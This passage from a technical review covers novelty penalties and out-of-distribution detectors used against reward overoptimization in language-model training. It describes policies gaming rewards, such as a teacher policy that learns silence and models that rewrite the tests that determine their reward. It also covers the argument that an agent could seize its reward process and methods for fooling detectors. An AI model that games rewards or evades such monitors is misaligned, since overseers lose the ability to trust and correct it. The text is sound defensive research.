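Instruction fine-tuning made repetition rarer in chat models, but repetition returned with reasoning models, which write a long chain of thought before they answer. In *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?*, Pipis, Garg and colleagues (2025) tested nine open reasoning models on problems from a high-school mathematics contest. They counted a response as a loop if any 30-token sequence appeared at least 20 times. All nine models looped at low temperature, a setting that concentrates sampling on the most probable tokens. A model with 1.5 billion parameters looped in 76% of its responses, and one with 32 billion from the same family looped in 37%.

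One cause they identify is directly relevant to novelty penalties. Suppose the training text takes a step forward 70% of the time and restates a known fact 30% of the time. A model that cannot tell the right step from four wrong ones divides the 70% evenly among the five, giving each 14%, so restating becomes its most probable move. A likelihood penalty would therefore penalize a correct but difficult step in a proof more than idle repetition.

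Larger models repeat themselves less, with diminishing returns. Li, Lan and colleagues (2023), in *Repetition In Repetition Out*, found that repetition under greedy decoding fell sharply as models grew to 6.7 billion parameters, but a 66-billion-parameter model still repeated itself a great deal. They trace the problem to repetition in the training data, which their models amplified more than tenfold.

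Loops also occur at higher temperatures. In *What LLMs Think When You Don't Tell Them What to Think About?*, Kwon and Zou (2026) sampled 256,000 texts from 16 models at a temperature of 1, excluding the least probable tokens at each step. The texts started from neutral openings such as "Let's break this down." Degenerate repetition occurred in 6.8% of them, ranging from 1.9% for DeepSeek models to 10.3% for Qwen models. More than 96% of the loops continued to the token limit. Kwon and Zou left out the formatting that normally marks a conversation, so these rates are probably higher than in ordinary use.

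Developers usually recommend temperatures between 0.6 and 1 for reasoning models, partly to prevent loops, according to *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning* (2026). Another precaution is to lower the probability of tokens that have already appeared. In *Lempel-Ziv Penalty*, Ginart, Kodali and colleagues (2025) tested two standard versions of this penalty on reasoning models. With the better one, they still found loops in up to about 4% of responses at low temperature. The other penalizes each token in proportion to how often it has occurred, and a model using it repeated one token until the penalty grew too large, then switched to repeating another. They also tested a penalty based on data compression, which detects repeated sequences in the recent text. It practically eliminated loops without lowering benchmark scores.

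Ginart and colleagues also report that the leading chat models mostly no longer need a repetition penalty, even under greedy decoding. This is only weak evidence that a likelihood penalty would keep out degenerate text, because greedy decoding doesn't search thoroughly for probable text. In Stahlberg and Byrne's experiment, the empty translation was the most probable one for over half the sentences, but greedy decoding never produced it. Policy training with a likelihood penalty could find probable text that greedy decoding misses.

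### Typical text and probable text

A biased coin shows why the most probable text differs from ordinary text. If a coin lands heads 60% of the time, the most probable sequence of 1,000 flips is all heads, with a log-probability of −511 nats. But almost every sequence the coin actually produces has about 600 heads and a log-probability near −673 nats, which is minus the entropy of the 1,000 flips. Sequences with log-probabilities close to this value make up the typical set. Each is far less probable than all heads, but there are so many that together they hold nearly all the probability. A detector that passes any sufficiently probable sequence would therefore pass 1,000 heads in a row, even though the coin would almost never produce that sequence.

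The same thing happens with images. *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* (2018) found that models trained to learn a probability density over CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs of animals and vehicles, gave higher density to SVHN, a set of house-number photographs they had never seen, than to CIFAR-10 images. The paper suggests that the models capture low-level statistics more than an image's content. The house numbers are smoother and less varied than the CIFAR-10 photographs, and smooth images are easy for the models to predict.

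A natural fix is to penalize text for being too probable as well as too improbable. *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality* (2019) applies this idea to batches of images, rejecting a batch if its average log-probability is too far above or below the value expected for familiar data. The test still failed with a model trained on CelebA, a collection of celebrity faces. CIFAR photographs came closer to the expected value than new faces did, so no threshold could reject the photographs and keep the faces.

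Charline Le Lan and Laurent Dinh made a more basic objection in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection* (2020). A probability density depends on the coordinates that describe the data. If y = f(x) for some reversible function f, then

p(y) = p(x)/|det J|,

where J is the matrix of derivatives of f. Stretching a region lowers its density and squeezing it raises the density, although the data are the same. One can always choose coordinates in which the density is uniform, so that no point is less likely than any other. Even a perfectly known density therefore does not determine which data are anomalous. That also requires a choice of representation, such as the reward model's internal features, which another family of detectors uses.

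Text is discrete, so relabelling strings doesn't change their probabilities. But the difficulty returns when we decide which strings count as the same output. Suppose a correct answer has a total probability of 0.9, spread evenly over a billion wordings, and a stock refusal has a single wording with a probability of 0.001. The refusal is then about a million times as probable as any single wording of the correct answer, even though the correct answer as a whole is 900 times as probable as the refusal.

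### Testing the repairs

The two-sided test is one of several ways to adjust a likelihood penalty. Length normalization divides the penalty by the number of tokens, which removes the advantage of short outputs. A likelihood ratio compares the base model with a second model, on the theory that text is familiar only if the base model predicts it better than the second model does. The table applies each method to five outputs, using invented but plausible numbers. Lower values mean more familiar text. The two-sided test uses an expected value of 600 nats. The last column uses a smaller language model as the second model. It predicts loops almost as well as the base model does but has a loss of 3.5 nats per token on prose.

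| Output | −log π₀, in nats | Per token | Distance from 600 | Relative to a smaller model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empty answer | 5 | 5 | 595 | 0 |
| Loop of 200 tokens | 10 | 0.05 | 590 | −2 |
| Loop of 150 tokens, then 50 random ones | 608 | 3.04 | 8 | −1 |
| Recited passage that the base model knows by heart | 20 | 0.1 | 580 | −680 |
| Ordinary prose | 600 | 3 | 0 | −100 |

Length normalization deals with empty answers but gives loops the highest scores. It works better in translation, where loops are not the main problem. On about half of their test set, Stahlberg and Byrne found that exact search reached a BLEU score of 36.4 with length normalization and 27.2 without it, compared with 37.0 for ordinary beam search. They still regard it as a heuristic that does not correct the model's underlying error. Yoshida and colleagues point out that a model may also assign a probability of one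 in a billion to copying its input. The copy is about as long as a real translation, so dividing by length does not remove its advantage on long inputs.

The two-sided test rejects the plain loop, but a policy can reach the expected total by adding random tokens to it. The likelihood ratio rejects both outputs, but only because the second model also predicts loops well. A second model based on word frequencies alone would assign loops as low a probability as prose, and the ratio would then favour the loop as strongly as raw likelihood does. When the second model is the smaller language model, the ratio instead favours memorized passages, such as a software licence.

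Combining the two-sided test with the likelihood ratio would reject all four bad outputs in the table. Adding conditions like this can work well when degenerate text takes few forms. For translation and short stories, Yoshida and colleagues fixed the output's length in advance, up to 12 tokens. Once that length allowed a complete sentence, the most probable text was nearly always fluent and relevant. In the larger LLaMA models they found several kinds of degenerate output, so fixing the length would not have been enough. A fluent answer that is false or flattering can also have exactly the same values as good prose in every column of the table, and a reward model trained on human preferences is likely to overrate such answers.

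### Why a KL penalty behaves differently

The KL penalty in the standard training objective also contains the base model's log-probability, so it may seem to have the same defect. Written out, the objective is

E[r] − β · KL(π ‖ π₀) = E[r] + β · E[log π₀(y|x)] + β · H(π),

where H(π) is the entropy of the policy, a measure of how varied its outputs are. The middle term is a likelihood penalty with λ = β, and the entropy term pulls the other way. If every output had the same reward, a likelihood penalty alone would make the policy always produce the single most probable string. With the KL penalty, the best policy would be the base model itself. Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *MIXCE*, describe the same split in the training of language models. They note that the likelihood term alone would lead a fully trained model to write the same most likely text every time, and that the entropy term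 counteracts this.

Adding a separate likelihood penalty to the KL penalty upsets the balance. The best policy becomes

π(y|x) ∝ π₀(y|x)^(1 + λ/β) · exp(r(x, y)/β),

which amounts to lowering the temperature of whole outputs. Suppose that the base model spreads nearly all its probability over e⁶⁰⁰ prose answers, each with probability e⁻⁶⁰⁰, that the loop has probability e⁻¹⁰, and that all rewards are equal. With λ = β, each probability is squared. The prose answers then have a total weight of e⁶⁰⁰ · e⁻¹²⁰⁰ = e⁻⁶⁰⁰, and the loop has a weight of e⁻²⁰, so the policy produces practically nothing but the loop. In this simplified case, the loop overtakes all the prose together once λ exceeds about 2% of β.

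A KL penalty alone avoids this collapse, but it does little to stop a policy from producing the loop if the loop earns a higher reward. A policy that always gives one particular answer has a KL divergence of −log π₀(y|x) nats from the base model. This is 10 nats for the loop and 600 for one particular prose answer. A policy can therefore adopt monotonous behaviour within an ordinary KL budget if the base model assigns high probability to continuing it.

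### Regularizing to an imitator

*RL, But Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) develops this weakness into a general argument. Developers use a KL penalty to keep a policy close to the behaviour of people they trust. They don't have those people's probability distribution, so they measure the penalty against a base model that imitates those people, and a policy can be close to the imitator without being close to the people. Suppose that the people never take some action and that the imitator gives it a probability of 1%. The people's KL divergence from the imitator is only 0.01 nats. A policy that copies the imitator exactly has zero divergence from the imitator but infinite divergence from the people.

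Their main theorem concerns an ideal imitator that uses Solomonoff induction. This is Bayesian prediction over all computable hypotheses, in which a hypothesis that takes a program of ℓ bits has prior weight 2^(−ℓ). Let K(z) be the length in bits of the shortest program that computes z. Take any utility function U, any event E that has just occurred for the first time, and any value v below the highest expected utility that any policy could reach. Then some policy has an expected utility above v, while its KL divergence from the imitator over the rest of the interaction is less than

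K(U) + K(E) + K(v · ξ) + d bits.

Here ξ is the probability the imitator assigned to the history so far, and d is a constant that covers some fixed code. One bit is about 0.69 nats.

For every program in the imitator's mixture, the proof constructs a variant that behaves like the original until E occurs and then pursues a utility above v. Describing E, U and the target takes a fixed number of extra bits, Δ, so the variant's prior weight is at least 2^(−Δ) times the original's. The two make identical predictions before E occurs, so data from that period can't shift weight between them. When E occurs, the imitator therefore still assigns a probability of at least 2^(−Δ) to people starting to maximize U. A policy that does so incurs a total penalty of at most Δ bits over the whole remaining interaction. If Δ is 20, that is at most about 14 nats, even if people never behaved that way and never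 would.

More training data barely helps, because other simple unprecedented events remain after the simplest ones have occurred. For example, the arrival of the trillionth time step takes few bits to describe. Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest event yet to occur grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. The policy can imitate people without penalty until such an event and then use its entire penalty budget.

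Replacing the KL divergence would not solve the problem. Under a limit on total variation distance, which is the largest difference between the probabilities two policies give to any set of outcomes, the best policy raises the probability only of actions that maximize the flawed utility. This is true even if the base policy imitates people perfectly. A finite KL divergence at least rules out actions that have zero probability under the base policy.

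The claim that near-maximal utility is harmful rests on a separate argument by Cohen and colleagues, not on the theorem. They argue that a capable agent could secure the highest reward by taking control of the process that awards it. Solomonoff induction is also uncomputable, and real language models only roughly resemble it. The practical question is whether a real base model gives appreciable probability to simple behaviour that people would not show.

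### A teacher that learned to say nothing

Cohen and colleagues trained a policy to play a teacher in conversation with a student. Mixtral-8x7B, an openly available base model, wrote the student's replies and served as the reference policy for the teacher. After each reply, a small classifier rated how positive the student sounded, from 0 to 1, and the teacher received that rating as its reward. Episodes lasted 256 tokens. An ordinary KL penalty was hard to tune, because either the penalty stopped constraining the policy once it found a high-reward strategy, or the policy never learned anything. They therefore built a policy network that could not exceed a fixed total KL budget per episode, and ran it with budgets of 10 and 20 nats.

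With a budget of 20 nats, the teacher policy learned to be silent. An empty reply from the student counted as neutral and earned 0.5, and many such replies fit into one episode when both sides were silent. The policy also switched from double to single line spacing, which made room for more. It used most of its budget on the first few turns. After that, the base model assigned high probability to further silence, so staying silent used almost no more of the budget. With 10 nats, the policy used its budget in the same way but only partly succeeded in keeping the conversation empty.

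GPT-3.5 Turbo rated the base model's teacher better than the 20-nat teacher in 88.7% of transcript pairs and better than the 10-nat teacher in 84.7%. Lengthening the episodes made silence more common under the 20-nat budget and left it about as common under the 10-nat budget, even though the budget per token was smaller. Cohen and colleagues conclude that developers should watch the total KL divergence of an episode instead of the average per token.

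A budget of 10 nats allows behaviour that the base model produces about once in 22,000 episodes. Cohen and colleagues doubt, though they did not measure it, that even one in 22,000 real conversations contains a teacher who repeatedly says nothing in response to remarks such as "I didn't want to bother you." If they are right, the policy was further from human behaviour than from the base model's imitation of it. They did only seven training runs in one artificial setting, and discarded one 10-nat run whose policy had learned to get much less reward. The experiment also leaves part of the theory untested, since silence is a simple behaviour whatever the reward. It does show that the base-model penalty for simple, unhelpful behaviour can be small, as the theory predicts, and that a policy can find such behaviour.

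A likelihood penalty would not have caught the silent teacher. Once the silence is established, the base model assigns high probability to each further empty turn, as it does to each further repetition in a loop.

### A pessimistic imitator

Cohen and colleagues propose changing the imitator instead of the penalty. The ideal Bayesian imitator averages over hypotheses about how people behave, so an action keeps some probability as long as one plausible hypothesis allows it. Their alternative keeps only the hypotheses with substantial posterior weight and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them assigns. Suppose two equally weighted hypotheses remain, and they assign an action probabilities of 1% and zero. The Bayesian imitator gives the action a probability of 0.5%, so a policy that always takes it has a KL divergence of 5.3 nats from the imitator. The pessimistic imitator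 gives it zero probability, so any finite limit on the divergence rules it out.

If the true description of the people's behaviour, h, is among the hypotheses kept, then the pessimistic probability of an action is never higher than its probability under h. It follows that

KL(π ‖ pessimistic imitator) ≥ KL(π ‖ h),

so any policy within a given budget of the imitator is also within that budget of the people. By setting the threshold for keeping hypotheses low enough, developers can make the chance of ever discarding h as small as they like. A lower threshold also keeps more hypotheses, which makes the imitator more cautious.

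Where the hypotheses disagree, the pessimistic probabilities add up to less than one, and the remainder is the probability that the agent asks a person for help. An earlier theorem by Cohen and two co-authors shows that the cubes of these help-request probabilities have a finite sum over all time, so requests become rare. Still, the agent may have to stop and wait for an answer, and keeping it close to human behaviour may prevent it from using superhuman abilities.

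The guarantee applies to an uncomputable imitator, and Cohen and colleagues leave open how to approximate it. They suggest that one could start with an ensemble of base models and take the minimum of their probabilities. But they hesitate to recommend this where failures could be catastrophic, unless there is a strong argument that the ensemble covers every relevant hypothesis. Base models trained on much the same text might all assign high probability to a silent teacher staying silent, and taking the minimum would then be no safer than using a single model.

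## Novelty measured in the reward model's internal features

A base model can assign high probability to worthless text, so other novelty penalties compare outputs by their features, the vectors a reward model computes internally. Each layer produces one such vector, called the hidden state, as the model processes a prompt and an output. The model computes its score from the last hidden state, the embedding e. Because preference training shapes these vectors, a repetitive answer's features may be far from those of good answers even when its text is very probable. The detector stores or summarizes the features of familiar outputs, usually the reference policy's, and penalizes outputs whose features differ.

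### Four measures of distance

Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, introduced the best-known detector of this kind, for image classifiers. It fits a normal distribution to the features of each class and measures how far a new image lies from the nearest one. A reward model has no classes, so one mean μ and one covariance matrix Σ are enough:

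D(e) = √((e − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (e − μ)).

The Mahalanobis distance measures how far an output is from familiar outputs, in standard deviations. If familiar outputs typically vary by 0.1 in one feature and by 10 in another, a shift of 1 counts as 10 in the first and 0.1 in the second. The distance is therefore large when an output breaks a pattern that familiar outputs follow closely. In one test, Lee and colleagues set the threshold of a detector based on this distance to accept 95% of familiar images. It rejected 90.9% of images from an unfamiliar set, compared with 45.6% for the best earlier method.

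The formula treats familiar features as a single oval cloud. If they form two clusters, such as short factual answers and long essays, the mean lies in the empty space between them, and an output located there has a distance of zero. Sun, Ming and colleagues (2022), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors*, avoid this by measuring the distance to the k-th nearest familiar example:

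r_k(e) = ‖z − z₍k₎‖, with z = e/‖e‖.

The distance to the k-th nearest familiar example is large only when fewer than k familiar examples lie nearby. On a classifier of small photographs, with k = 50, this method accepted 29% of unfamiliar images on average, against 38% for Mahalanobis distance, though Mahalanobis distance was much better at rejecting house numbers and much worse on a set of scenes. The method also scales every feature vector to length 1, which discards its original length. If the reward is φ · e and nothing in the network fixes the length of the feature vector e, an output with features ten times as large gets ten times the reward at the same distance.

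Energy scores use the network's outputs instead of its hidden features. For a classifier with outputs f₁, …, f_K, the energy is

E = −log Σ exp(f_k),

which is high when no class receives a high output. A reward model with a single output has E = −r, so subtracting λE gives (1 + λ)r. The ranking stays the same, and the penalty only strengthens the optimization. An energy penalty therefore needs a model with several outputs, such as one that sorts answers into grades.

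Random network distillation measures novelty by prediction error. A target network T has random weights that never change, and a predictor network P learns to reproduce its outputs on familiar data. The novelty of a new input is

‖P(x, y) − T(x, y)‖²,

which is large when the familiar examples gave the predictor little information about the target's output there. Researchers developed the method to reward agents for exploring new situations. Zanger, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *On the Equivalence of Random Network Distillation, Deep Ensembles, and Bayesian Inference*, prove that for infinitely wide networks the expected error equals the variance of an ensemble, up to a factor of two. In that limit, both quantities depend on which inputs the training data contain and not on their labels. A bias shared by all the annotators would leave no trace in either.

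### Prediction error as a penalty

Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, use prediction error to penalize candidates in best-of-n sampling. Their target is not a random network but the first ten layers of the frozen reward model, OASST DeBERTa. The predictor is a simpler network that learns to reproduce the tenth layer's hidden state. It trains on up to 5,000 examples built from GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems, with answers written by the policy, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. This requires no labels. The penalized score is

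s(x, y) = r(x, y) − λ · ‖P(x, y) − T(x, y)‖²,

after rescaling the reward and the error to have mean 0 and variance 1.

Yu and colleagues sampled n answers per problem, with n up to 512, and checked the selected answer against the correct one. They used the same predictor for MATH-500, which has harder maths problems, and for BIG-Bench Hard, which mostly tests other kinds of reasoning. The table gives the highest accuracy at any n, followed by the accuracy at n = 512.

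| Benchmark | Reward model alone | Reward model with penalty | Penalty alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 79.3%, 71.5% | 82.6%, 81.1% | 81.3%, 80.3% |
| MATH-500 | 11.5%, 8.5% | 12.3%, 10.1% | 13.6%, 11.9% |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 17.3%, 1.7% | 18.5%, 11.0% | 22.9%, 22.1% |

On GSM8K, accuracy with the penalty was still 81.1% at n = 512, above the reward model's peak of 79.3% without it. The paper describes accuracy as rising steadily with n, but the table shows it falling 1.5 points after its peak. On BIG-Bench Hard, the penalty slowed overoptimization but did not stop it, and the penalized score fell 7.5 points after its peak. Ignoring the reward model altogether worked twice as well on that benchmark as applying the penalty.

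The penalty also counted for more than the reward on GSM8K. The paper gives the penalty's weight as 0.2 in one place and 0.8 in another. This weight seems to be the penalty's share of the combined score, since 1 means the penalty alone in the comparison of weights. A weight of 0.8, which makes the penalty count four times as much as the reward, gave a final accuracy of 81.0%, close to the main result, while 0.2 gave only 72.5%.

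The choice of target mattered a great deal. With a random network as the target and the same weight, final accuracy was 74.9%, and peak accuracy was slightly below the reward model's own. Predictors with the reward model's full architecture had about half the error of simpler ones on familiar answers, but final accuracy was lower with them, at 78% to 80% against 81% to 82%. Yu and colleagues explain that a very good predictor can also reproduce the features of unfamiliar answers, so its error no longer distinguishes them from familiar ones.

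Yu and colleagues attribute part of the penalty's effect to formatting, because answers were required to include a marker before the final number. On a problem asking for the difference between two people's laundry, the reward model ranked a long answer first out of 1,000, although it reached 50 pounds instead of 100 and left out the marker. The penalty moved it to 996th place. In another example, a short, correct answer with the marker rose from 976th place to first. A filter that discarded answers without the marker might therefore produce some of the same gain, but Yu and colleagues did not test one. Formatting may matter even more on BIG-Bench Hard, where many questions are multiple choice and guessing should score well above 1.7%.

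### A linear theorem

Yu and colleagues also prove that the penalty helps in a simplified setting. Each output is a vector y drawn from a normal distribution with mean zero. The true reward, θ* · y, depends only on the part of y in a subspace V. The learned reward, θ̂ · y, matches the true reward inside V but also depends on y⊥, the part of y outside V. The predictor's training data lie entirely in V.

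In the simplest version, the predictor and target are matrices with random starting values W₀ and W*. Training on examples from V changes only how the predictor acts on V, where it comes to match the target exactly. Outside V, it keeps its random starting values, so the remaining error is

P(y) − T(y) = (W₀ − W*) y⊥.

If the networks have enough outputs, the length of this error vector is nearly proportional to ‖y⊥‖. The learned reward for y exceeds the true reward by at most ‖θ̂⊥‖ · ‖y⊥‖, where θ̂⊥ is the part of θ̂ outside V. A large enough λ therefore makes the penalized reward a lower bound on the true reward, apart from a small approximation error. (The penalty uses the error vector's length in the proof and its squared length in the experiments.) On average, the selected output's true reward is then at most about λ · E‖y⊥‖ below the best candidate's, for any n. The best candidate's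 reward grows like √(2 log n), so this gap becomes small relative to it as n increases. Yu and colleagues reach the same conclusion for a network with one hidden layer.

Without the penalty, best-of-n obtains a fixed fraction of the best candidate's reward,

1/√(1 + b²/a²),

where a is the standard deviation of the true reward and b that of the learned reward's error. This is the shrinkage example with 100 answers again, in which equal amounts of quality and error gave 71% of the best available quality. True reward rises with n in this setting even without a penalty, so the theorem doesn't cover the decline that the experiments are about.

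The guarantee also requires very large n if outputs vary in many irrelevant ways. With a = b = 1 and n = 512, the best candidate has a true reward of about 3.0, and unpenalized selection gets 2.1. If y⊥ has a single dimension, subtracting ‖y⊥‖ exactly cancels every overestimate, and selection gets about 2.9. If y⊥ has 1,000 dimensions but the learned reward responds to only one, ‖y⊥‖ comes almost entirely from irrelevant variation, and subtracting it lowers the result from the unpenalized 2.1 to 1.9.

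The experiments also depart from the theorem's central assumption. They train the predictor on answers from the same policy that writes the candidates, so any features outside V in the candidates also appear in the training data. A perfect predictor would have no error on either set. The penalty works in practice because the predictor learns common answers better than rare ones, which the theorem does not model.

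### Errors that the features do not record

If two outputs have the same features, every detector that uses only those features gives them the same penalty. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) trained an image classifier on airplanes, cats and trucks, then tested whether Mahalanobis distance could pick out dogs. The classifier had never needed to tell cats from dogs, and the features of the two overlapped heavily. Given one dog and one familiar image, Mahalanobis distance would rank the dog as less familiar only 53.7% of the time, barely better than chance.

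A better distance formula cannot fully separate familiar inputs from unfamiliar ones when their features overlap. Li and colleagues trained classifiers on features from familiar and unfamiliar images, using labels that no real detector has, and the classifiers still could not fully separate the harder sets. Energy scores have the same limit because they are calculated from the network's outputs, which depend on the same features.

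A further problem with reward models is that the score and the penalty depend on the same features. Suppose a reward model's features record whether an answer cites a source but not whether the source exists. An invented citation then gets the same reward and the same penalty as a real one, so the score and the penalty fail together. Using an earlier layer, as Yu and colleagues do, may help, but only if that layer contains information that later layers discard.

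Even when the features do differ, the detector may give the difference too little weight. Li and colleagues improved Mahalanobis distance by more than ten percentage points on average, on the same ranking measure, by keeping only the feature directions that best separated the unfamiliar images. But the best directions for one kind of unfamiliar image made other kinds harder to detect, so developers using this method on a reward model would need to know in advance which kind of unfamiliar output the policy will produce.

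A policy may also be able to raise its score a lot without appearing unfamiliar. Let the reward be φ · e, and let σ_r be its standard deviation over familiar outputs. Moving t units of Mahalanobis distance from the mean in the direction Σφ raises the reward by t · σ_r, the largest increase possible at that distance. With 100 features, an ordinary output lies about √100 = 10 units from the mean, because it deviates a little in every direction. An output that lies 10 units out along Σφ but is otherwise average would score ten standard deviations above the mean, and the detector would treat it as ordinary. There may be no text with exactly these features. But Σφ combines the traits that accompany high scores in familiar outputs, possibly including length or a confident tone, so the penalty is weakest against exaggerating those traits.

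The predictor may also have a large error on an unusually good answer, such as a proof that the policy finds once in 500 attempts, because its training data contained few like it. On a problem that the policy usually gets wrong, the most typical answers are wrong. As n grows, selecting by the penalty alone favours ever more typical answers, so it benefits little from the rare correct ones.

### Policies trained against the penalty

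Yu and colleagues keep the policy fixed in their experiments. Best-of-512 sampling moves at most about 5.2 nats from that policy and can select a joint failure only if one appears among 512 ordinary samples. Training the policy can make such outputs steadily more common. *Adversarial vulnerability of powerful near out-of-distribution detection* (2022) reports that Mahalanobis detectors for images are vulnerable to deliberate attack, and training might have a similar effect.

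In *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025) trained policies with a feature-based penalty. Their reward model, InfoRM, compresses each output into a vector before scoring it, and its training discourages the vector from keeping information that doesn't help predict preferences. The policy's reward is r − γ · D, where D is the output's Mahalanobis distance from the reference policy's outputs in this compressed space, and γ sets the penalty's strength. They used PPO to train four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, and GPT-4 compared the resulting answers. The table gives wins and losses for the penalized Llama 2 policy; the remaining comparisons were ties.

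| Opponent | Helpfulness prompts | Harmlessness prompts |
|---|---|---|
| InfoRM without a penalty | 28.2% won, 24.2% lost | 39.2% won, 16.3% lost |
| InfoRM with a KL penalty | 57.0% won, 13.0% lost | 30.0% won, 24.2% lost |

With a standard reward model, the win rate against the reference policy fell late in training. InfoRM alone prevented this fall on helpfulness prompts, and adding the distance penalty reduced the remaining fall on harmlessness prompts. The distance penalty is therefore compatible with ordinary reinforcement learning, and constrained the policy less than a KL penalty where InfoRM was already reliable.

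It is less clear how much optimization the penalty can withstand. The main results show the win rate during training but not how far the policies moved in nats, and there was no gold reward. Miao and colleagues also count outliers in the compressed space and find few among the penalized policies' outputs. This is weak evidence, because those policies were trained to reduce the same distance used to identify outliers. GPT-4 separately checked for reward hacking, but its instructions listed known patterns such as excessive caution and repetition, so it could have missed a new one.

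The result may not extend to ordinary reward models either. Miao and colleagues found that outliers in a standard reward model's features did not reliably correspond to reward hacking. Even in InfoRM's compressed space, plain Euclidean distance and cosine distance did poorly at separating hacked answers from others.

Some methods respond to unfamiliar features by updating the reward model during training. Srivastava, Nalli and colleagues, in *Outlier-Aware Preference Optimization for Large Language Models*, use an energy-based score to find examples that the reward model may misjudge, then collect new labels for them. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* instead gives the reward model access to the policy's hidden states as they change. Its evidence for this choice includes a comparison of eight overoptimized responses with eight normal ones, in which the two groups' hidden states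 clearly differed.

Wu and Tang (2026), in *From Rebound to Remedy*, base a penalty on the policy's own hidden states. They trained two small models on programming problems and let them rewrite the tests that determined their reward. They used 60 pairs of everyday sentences to compute a direction in the hidden states that corresponds to taking illegitimate shortcuts. Outputs that rewrote the tests scored higher on this direction than other outputs 97% of the time. During training, they subtracted 2 · max(z, 0) from the reward, where z is an output's score on this direction, standardized across outputs for the same problem. They report that this suppressed hacking more robustly than removing the direction from the hidden states during generation.

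The penalty ignores negative values of z because a bonus for low scores would teach the policy to suppress the signal. A policy can still avoid the penalty by hacking in a way that does not raise its score on this direction. It has more freedom to do so than a policy trained against a frozen reward model, because training changes the network that produces the features. Wu and Tang found that the shortcut direction stayed almost the same after reinforcement learning, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.99, but they checked this on models trained without the penalty.

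## Adversarial attacks on out-of-distribution detectors

Several of the novelty penalties in reward learning, including Mahalanobis distance, come from image classification, where researchers have attacked detectors since at least 2017. An adversarial example is an image whose pixels have been changed slightly so that a classifier mislabels it, though it looks the same to a person. Building classifiers that label these images correctly proved hard, so many researchers tried to detect and reject the images instead. Others built detectors for images of a kind the classifier was not trained on, such as a house number shown to a classifier of animals. Both kinds of detector have tended to do well in their designers' tests but badly against attacks aimed at them. How far this record applies to language policies depends on whether their training searches for outputs that fool the detector, as an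 attacker would.

### What a test score measures

The usual metric for a detector is the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. The curve plots the share of out-of-distribution inputs caught against the share of in-distribution inputs wrongly flagged, as the detection threshold varies. The area equals the probability that the detector gives a random out-of-distribution input a higher score than a random in-distribution one. Guessing gives 50% and perfect separation gives 100%.

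Suppose a detector scores 999 of every 1,000 out-of-distribution inputs as less familiar than any in-distribution input, and the remaining one as more familiar than all of them. Its AUROC on a representative test set is 99.9%. If someone searches for inputs that the detector misses and finds only these exceptions, its AUROC on the search results is zero, because they are not a representative sample of out-of-distribution inputs.

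A detector can also have a high AUROC and still be useless, because AUROC averages over thresholds that nobody would choose. If 5% of familiar inputs score higher than every foreign input, and the rest score lower, the AUROC is 95%. But with a threshold strict enough to flag only 1% of familiar inputs, the detector catches no foreign inputs. Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, therefore recommend reporting at least the share of attacks caught at a false alarm rate of 1%. Tramèr (2021), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, left out detectors evaluated only by AUROC, because AUROC gives no useful bound on robustness.

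### Searching for an input that passes

Carlini and Wagner's attack on an undefended classifier starts from an image x and looks for a nearby image x′ that the classifier assigns to a chosen wrong class t. It uses gradient descent on the pixels to

minimize ‖x′ − x‖² + c · ℓ(x′), with ℓ(x′) = max(max over i ≠ t of Zᵢ(x′) − Zₜ(x′), −κ).

Here Zᵢ is the network's raw output for class i. The loss ℓ falls as Zₜ rises relative to the largest other output, and stops falling once Zₜ exceeds that output by κ. The constant c sets the trade-off between causing a wrong answer and keeping the change small. Other attacks instead limit the perturbation to a fixed size ε. They repeatedly take a step that lowers the loss, then move the image back to the nearest point within ε of the original.

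To attack a detector as well, one adds a term for it:

minimize ‖x′ − x‖² + c · (ℓ(x′) + max(u(x′) − u₀, 0)),

where u is the detector's score and u₀ the level that the attacker wants to get below. Any detector with a usable gradient can go into this formula. When Carlini and Wagner attacked a detector based on the density of familiar examples, they set u₀ so that the finished image looked more typical than half the training images.

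For out-of-distribution images, the attacker may only need to lower u. *Out-of-Distribution Data* (Karunanayake, Gunawardena et al., 2024) defines a detector as robust if it still correctly classifies an input as in-distribution or out-of-distribution after any change of size up to ε. Attackers test this by following the gradient of the detector's score instead of the classifier's loss.

A linear example shows why small changes to an image can have a large effect on a classifier's output. A CIFAR-10 photograph has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values each, or 3,072 numbers. Suppose the classifier's score for the wrong class is a weighted sum of these numbers, with every weight either 1 or −1. Randomly adding ε to or subtracting it from each number typically moves the sum by √3,072 · ε, or about 55ε, because most of the changes cancel. Adding ε where the weight is 1 and subtracting it where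 the weight is −1 raises the sum by 3,072ε.

Now we add a linear detector with weights of the same size, whose alarm rises with three quarters of those helpful changes and falls with the rest. Making all the changes raises the alarm by 1,536ε. But if the attacker makes the 768 changes that lower the alarm and only 768 of those that raise it, the alarm stays where it was and the classifier's sum still moves by 1,536ε. To restore the full effect on the classifier, the attacker has to double ε, and the changes may still be too small to see.

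### Ten detectors in 2017

Carlini and Wagner tested ten detectors from seven recent papers against attackers with three levels of knowledge. A zero-knowledge attacker does not know the detector exists. A perfect-knowledge attacker knows the detector and its parameters and tries to fool both it and the classifier. A limited-knowledge attacker knows how the developers built the detector but has no access to the trained version. Most of the original papers had used only weak, zero-knowledge attacks, such as the fast gradient sign method, which shifts every pixel by the same amount in the direction that most increases the classifier's error.

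The table shows four of the ten detectors. MNIST is a set of handwritten digits. Distortion is the average distance between the original and the attacked image, measured as the square root of the summed squared pixel changes. The table gives distortion without and with the detector.

| Detector and dataset | Result when the attack ignored the detector | Result when the attack targeted it | Distortion |
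|---|---|---|---|
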